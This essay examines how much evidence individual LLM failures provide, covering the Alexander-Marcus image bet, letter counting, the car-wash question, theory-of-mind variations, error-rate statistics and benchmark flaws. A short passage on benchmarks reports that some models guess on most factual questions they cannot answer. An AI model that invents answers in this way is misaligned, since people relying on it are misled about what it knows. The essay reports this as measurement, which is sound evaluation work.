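Alexander's post of June 2022 had meanwhile led to a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor about whether image models would learn to combine the parts of a scene as instructed, an ability known as compositionality. Alexander (2025) set out the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. A model would produce ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for three of the five prompts.

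Taking the best of ten is generous, because a model that got a scene right only one time in five would still have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one correct picture. Even so, DALL-E 2 scored none out of five at the start. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with pictures from Google's Imagen, but evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI counted only one of the five prompts as correct. He withdrew the claim in October, as he records in his list of *Mistakes*. Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024 and counted two as correct. It expected him to win by 2025 but wondered how well the bet measured understanding of images. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won. Vitor conceded, though he complained that Alexander had changed terms and announced results without consulting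 him.

Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but not the conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they might have been in the training data. He wrote a new prompt that asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed it four times in a row. Alexander (2025), in *Open Thread 390*, answered that the model easily handled other prompts about as difficult as the originals.

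Marcus's own article supports Alexander on this narrower point. Marcus had asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds up a blue frisbee and a red basketball rests on it. GPT-4o drew this correctly, and the scene was new but much like the ones in the bet, so memorised prompts are an unlikely explanation for the five successes. But the stage prompt has more characters, with stranger bodies, and Alexander reported that a longer prompt of his own had also failed. By mid-2025, the best model could handle scenes like those in the bet but not ones that were much more crowded. Other models were further behind. In June, Marcus asked Google's Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut and got none right in four attempts (Marcus, 2025, *Image generation*).

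Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In 2026 they were, at least in images of unusual bodies. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking image models for a spider with one particular leg missing. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came closest, producing a seven-legged spider with the wrong leg missing.

### Counting letters and washing cars in 2026

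Models in 2026 still failed on some questions of the kind people had sent to the tracker, although they had become much better at them. Letter counting is the best-known example. According to The Argument, most 2024 models miscounted the letters in a word about half the time. In January 2025, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* found that GPT-4o confused the positions of letters, while o1 more or less got them right. The usual explanation is that software splits text into chunks before the model processes it, so the model does not receive individual letters.

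On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could at last count the letter r in "strawberry". TechRadar (2026) reported that users then asked about "cranberry" and got wrong answers. This is a clear case of a model passing a famous question while still failing similar ones. A person who can count the letters in "strawberry" can also count them in "cranberry". Without knowing how many times users tried, we cannot say how often ChatGPT failed on "cranberry".

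Researchers have rewritten well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answer becomes trivial. Models that solve the originals often fail the easy versions because they fall back on what they have memorised, even when they can solve a differently worded problem that needs the same logic. Familiarity with a question, which usually raises a model's score, lowers it here. Bill Benzon's variant of the Towers of Hanoi, one of the tracker's first entries, is a puzzle of this type.

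A prominent test question for simple physical reasoning in 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks scored 51 runs across several companies' models that May and counted 21 failures, 11 clear passes and 19 answers in between. With step-by-step thinking switched off, four successive versions of ChatGPT's model, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word. This suggests that one stock response survived three updates, so counting it as four separate reasoning errors would be misleading.

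A single question, however popular, cannot show how well models handle a whole class of questions. *BrainBench* (March 2026) used 100 commonsense questions in 20 categories, all meant to be very easy for people and to exploit known weaknesses of LLMs. GPT-4o got about 40 per cent right, GPT-5.4 models 70 to 74 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude models 74 to 80 per cent. Patches for individual questions are unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points or more over GPT-4o on such a varied set. The models still made errors when the questions were asked in Chinese, so English wording was not the only cause. Questions with an unstated physical constraint, like the one about the car wash, were among the hardest, and the models averaged 40 per cent on them. That category had only five questions and the average includes GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of how the best models of the time did on such questions.

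## How much a failure should count against benchmark trends

Marcus and Davis thought the errors revealed something about how LLMs work, as well as how unreliable they were. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system with a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things in the world behave, would not make certain simple errors.
2. LLMs make these errors in many domains.
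3. Therefore LLMs lack a world model.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus replied to Alexander that the failures were evidence that researchers should seriously consider other approaches. Alexander had written as though Marcus called them proof, which he had not. Marcus put the chance that AI would need a new approach at 90 per cent, against Alexander's 60.

### Do the errors show a missing world model?

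The claim that a world model would prevent the errors is most plausible where very basic knowledge is enough to avoid them. Marcus has given the example of lawyers who cite court cases that don't exist. Databases of real cases are easy to get, and it is common sense not to cite a case that doesn't exist.

Alexander replied that people make silly mistakes too. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he described putting Marcus's GPT questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, while GPT-3 got 63 per cent. The figures match 11 and 9.5 correct answers on the fifteen prompts in *My Bet*. A lead of one and a half questions is far too small to show who reasons better, especially as earlier GPT models had failed all of these prompts. But Alexander's argument only requires that the child got some wrong. Few people would say that a five-year-old has no idea how the world works,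 so having a world model evidently does not rule out such errors.

His evidence about adults is less clear. He quoted the psychologist Alexander Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked him the colour of the bears there. The peasant had seen only black bears and would not talk about what he had not seen. His refusal may have been caution about strangers' claims rather than a failure of logic.

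Marcus answered that a machine deserves no credit for sharing human weaknesses, because nobody could claim to have built a general intelligence by building something that gets arithmetic wrong. That is a sensible standard for engineers, but it does not support the premise, which is about what an error reveals. The weaker premise that a system with a good world model would rarely make such errors still holds. Under that premise, a single failure is weak evidence, and we need to know how often the model fails.

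The claim that LLMs make these errors in many domains was clearly true of GPT-3, and the *BrainBench* scores showed that LLMs still made them on some easy questions in 2026. In his June 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus argued that the test was whether the same general kind of failure recurred, rather than whether models still failed on the particular strings he and Davis had tried. He listed six kinds, including failures of biological, physical and social reasoning, and saw no sign that newer models had solved any of them.

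This is a fair reply to anyone who fixes one prompt and declares the problem solved. But "physical reasoning" is so broad that a single new error would keep the claim true, even if the model had become a hundred times more accurate. Marcus expected that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 where one had been enough before. That would be a real improvement, but his list of six kinds would not show it. A proper test would define the kind of question in advance and draw new examples from it.

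Even frequent errors can have more than one cause. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) examined a report that GPT-3.5 could work out other people's beliefs about as well as a nine-year-old. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the sentence about her belief with "chocolate", giving the word a probability of 99 per cent. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" 95 per cent. It gave 98 per cent when Sam could not read and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

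Ullman concluded that the model probably had nothing like an understanding of other minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found a narrower explanation by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. Their results suggest that LLMs often fail to infer that seeing a transparent container means recognising what is in it. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers removed many of the errors by stating such inferences in the story. This partly supports Marcus, since the errors came from a weakness in knowledge of the physical world. But if adding one sentence corrects the answer, the model's understanding of the world was incomplete, which is a much smaller defect than having no understanding.

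Alexander also objected that one model's failures are weak evidence about a much larger model. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the numbers set in training, and GPT-3 had about a hundred billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, which he called the "irresponsible answer". He asked why a later model should not solve all reasoning problems if GPT-2 could solve 20 per cent of them and GPT-3 could solve 40 per cent. Two invented points don't establish a trend, and he was about 50 per cent confident in this picture. He also declined Marcus's bet on GPT-4, because he too expected it to fail often. But he gave a 66 per cent chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and the retests of old failures have moved in that direction.

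### Can do it, does it reliably, does it as people do

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same failures to answer different questions. Gwern was asking whether a model can do something at all. In notes on GPT-3 that he began in 2020, he wrote that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A bad prompt, an unlucky sample or the way software splits text into chunks can hide an ability, so the test is whether any prompt works. Gwern used Marcus and Davis's pre-test on AI Dungeon as a warning because, according to him, the game answered the first custom prompt with the older GPT-2.

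The rule needs a limit, because anyone who tries enough prompts will eventually get a yes-or-no question right by luck. A success shows an ability only if chance, memorisation and hints in the prompt are unlikely explanations. Failures can also be evidence that a model lacks an ability. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of telling whether a string of digits has an odd or even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added, which he took as a sign that the model was learning nothing from them. This is much better evidence that the ability is missing than one wrong answer would be.

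Ullman proposed nearly the opposite rule, that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then completely fails on 213 × 261. Its average success rate is over 99 per cent, but it has probably memorised a table. The failure deserves more weight here because only the hard question distinguishes a machine with a table from one that can multiply, since both would pass the hundred easy ones.

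Ullman's rule suits questions about method, including whether a model does something as people do, provided that the rival explanations make different predictions about the failure. It is a poor guide to how often a model goes wrong. Ullman did not list every variation he tried, so his paper gives no failure rate. A single failure can also be fragile. When he asked indirectly about the transparent bag, by having the model complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, the model favoured popcorn. An earlier version of the paper had reported chocolate, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt.

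Pinker, a cognitive scientist, separated the engineering question of whether larger models will become more capable from the scientific question of whether human language works like GPT-3, in a letter first published on Scott Aaronson's blog. An aeroplane can outfly a bird without flying as a bird does. He thought the failures of common sense in Marcus and Davis's tests were one piece of evidence that GPT-3 was unlike us. Another was that it needed half a trillion words of training, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language after three years.

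Pinker's distinction is useful, and the training comparison would hold even if GPT-3 had never made an error. But he added that, given the rest of the evidence, even a model free of these errors would not show that people work like a GPT. That is reasonable only if such a model would still be some evidence that they do, because if failures count against a hypothesis, their absence must count at least slightly for it.

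A model's reliability on a task depends on how often it succeeds, which neither Gwern's rule nor Ullman's can measure. A success on the twentieth prompt is no help to someone who will ask once, and a striking failure may be very rare. The acceptable success rate also depends on the task. Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, remarked that 70 per cent would be great for free throws in basketball but is terrible for multiplication.

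Critics can also exaggerate how weak these systems are. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers working on language software understated what the best systems could do, often by citing the failures of old ones. BERT, a model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance on one set of Winograd schemas, while the newer DeBERTa got 96 per cent. Yet none of the ten papers analysing such models that Bowman sampled from a 2021 conference covered a model released since the summer of 2019.

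Bowman also objected to test sets that consist only of questions some model got wrong. That model scores zero on the set however good it is, so its score doesn't measure its ability. Even a careful person would score zero on a set built from their disagreements with the majority. A test made from the tracker's rows would have the same flaw if used to grade the ChatGPT of January 2023. Bowman worried that companies would see their systems working and stop listening to critics who said the systems understood nothing, even when the same critics were right about bias and other harms.

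### What a failure does to the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a tester writes many new variants of a question, draws ten at random, and the model fails six. If the true error rate is 50 per cent, the chance of exactly six failures is 210 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 21 per cent, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six questions out of ten. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the chance is 210 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁴, or about 1 in 374,000. The result is about 77,000 times more likely at the higher rate. Someone who had thought the 5 per cent rate a thousand times more probable than the 50 per cent rate should now favour the 50 per cent rate by about 77 to 1.

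This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which they would not be if the variants all drew the same stock answer.

A single reported failure is much weaker, and how much weaker depends on how many attempts the tester made to find it:

| Attempts made | Chance of at least one failure at a 50% error rate | Chance at a 5% error rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
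| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 1.006 |
| Millions | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 |

When users have tried millions of prompts, a single reported failure barely helps distinguish a model that fails half the time from one that fails one time in twenty, because both would produce many failures.

Successes need the same treatment. If a model makes no errors in a series of independent trials, statisticians can put a rough upper limit on its error rate by dividing three by the number of trials. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, because a model that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 300. GPT-4's perfect score on Alexander's fifteen prompts would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 18 per cent, even if those prompts had been a random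 sample. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 questions and no failures.

### Benchmarks have weaknesses too

A benchmark records right answers as well as wrong ones, so we can calculate an error rate from it. By late 2026, scores had risen very quickly. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the tier was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent.

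However, the choice of tasks makes a great difference. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3 per cent for its own Fable 5.2. The best agent a year earlier had scored 2.5 per cent. Scores rose steeply on both benchmarks, but the same model could be nearly perfect on one and fail about four-fifths of the other.

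Averages can hide errors as well. A model that fails every question in one of twenty equal categories and passes all the others scores 95 per cent, but someone whose work falls in that category can't rely on it. A score also may not show whether a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The firm had earlier reported rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

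These rates cover only the questions whose answers a model didn't know, so a model that knew 90 per cent of the answers and guessed on 59 per cent of the rest would be wrong about 6 per cent of the time overall. They give mixed evidence for the old complaint that LLMs make things up. Some of the best models still did it often, but the low figures for Gemini suggest that it is not a fixed property of LLMs.

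Benchmarks can also be contaminated when models train on the test questions. Ullman refused to publish a program for generating more variants because developers could train on its output, and he apologised for the help his paper might give them. Any tester faces this awkward choice, because publishing questions lets outsiders check them but also lets models learn them. Some benchmarks are faulty from the start. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes problems with HellaSwag, a widely used commonsense test, including ungrammatical answer options. Models often chose the same answer even when testers replaced the question with irrelevant text. The survey also cites Davis's review of 139 commonsense benchmarks, which found mislabelled answers and narrow coverage.

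The software around a model can change its score too. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent with one set-up and 99 per cent with another. By Gwern's rule, the higher score shows what the model can do, though a user with the wrong set-up may not get that performance.

Marcus (2026) called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He had long campaigned for AI with explicit, symbolic world models, and he felt vindicated that Astra seemed to build them while solving the test. He said the key question was how robust this ability was. If he is right about what Astra does, the conclusion that LLMs lack a world model no longer holds for every system built on an LLM. A list of failures cannot settle the remaining dispute, which is about how often the world model works and on which tasks.

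Marcus remained critical of the technology's reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (13 November 2026), he wrote that studies showing a lack of financial return seemed to confirm his warnings. Such studies are indirect evidence at best, since a company can fail to profit from a reliable tool. Davis's position on the newest models is harder to establish because the latest tests on his list date from July 2025, when ChatGPT's mathematics had impressed him.

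Selection was also still a problem with reported successes. When OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. On X, Marcus made the same complaint about AI mathematics. The complaint is a good one and applies equally to the tracker.

The objection that enthusiasts choose their examples afterwards has less force against the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that people had for decades named this problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nobody could say that enthusiasts had picked it because it turned out to be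 easy for AI.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that the achievement would generalise. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a vast library of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus was right that a mathematical proof is weak evidence of how well AI handles tax returns, but the same reasoning makes a failure such as a spider with the wrong leg missing weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

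### What a failure report needs

Marcus once passed on a reader's example with the note "prompt and exact model unknown". Nobody can repeat such a test, so it can't help estimate a failure rate. Bowman's rule is a good start. Researchers should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

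Estimating an error rate requires the exact prompts and settings, the number of attempts, every result, and a marking rule fixed before the test. Testers also have to explain how they chose the questions, because the rate applies only to questions of that sort. To compare the model with people, testers should give both the same questions under similar conditions.

Davis met several of these requirements in an early test of GPT-3. Users had found that they could tell the model to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions, and Davis wanted to see whether it would also say this to sensible ones. He added examples to the prompt to help it, allowed it to answer "I don't know", and published every question he ran with that prompt. GPT-3 dismissed some meaningful questions as nonsense and said it did not know the answers to many easy ones. Because Davis chose the questions himself, the error rate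 applies only to his set.

The number of questions needed depends on the claim. Ten random questions are often enough to tell an error rate of 50 per cent from one of 5 per cent, but telling 2 per cent from 1 per cent takes roughly a thousand.
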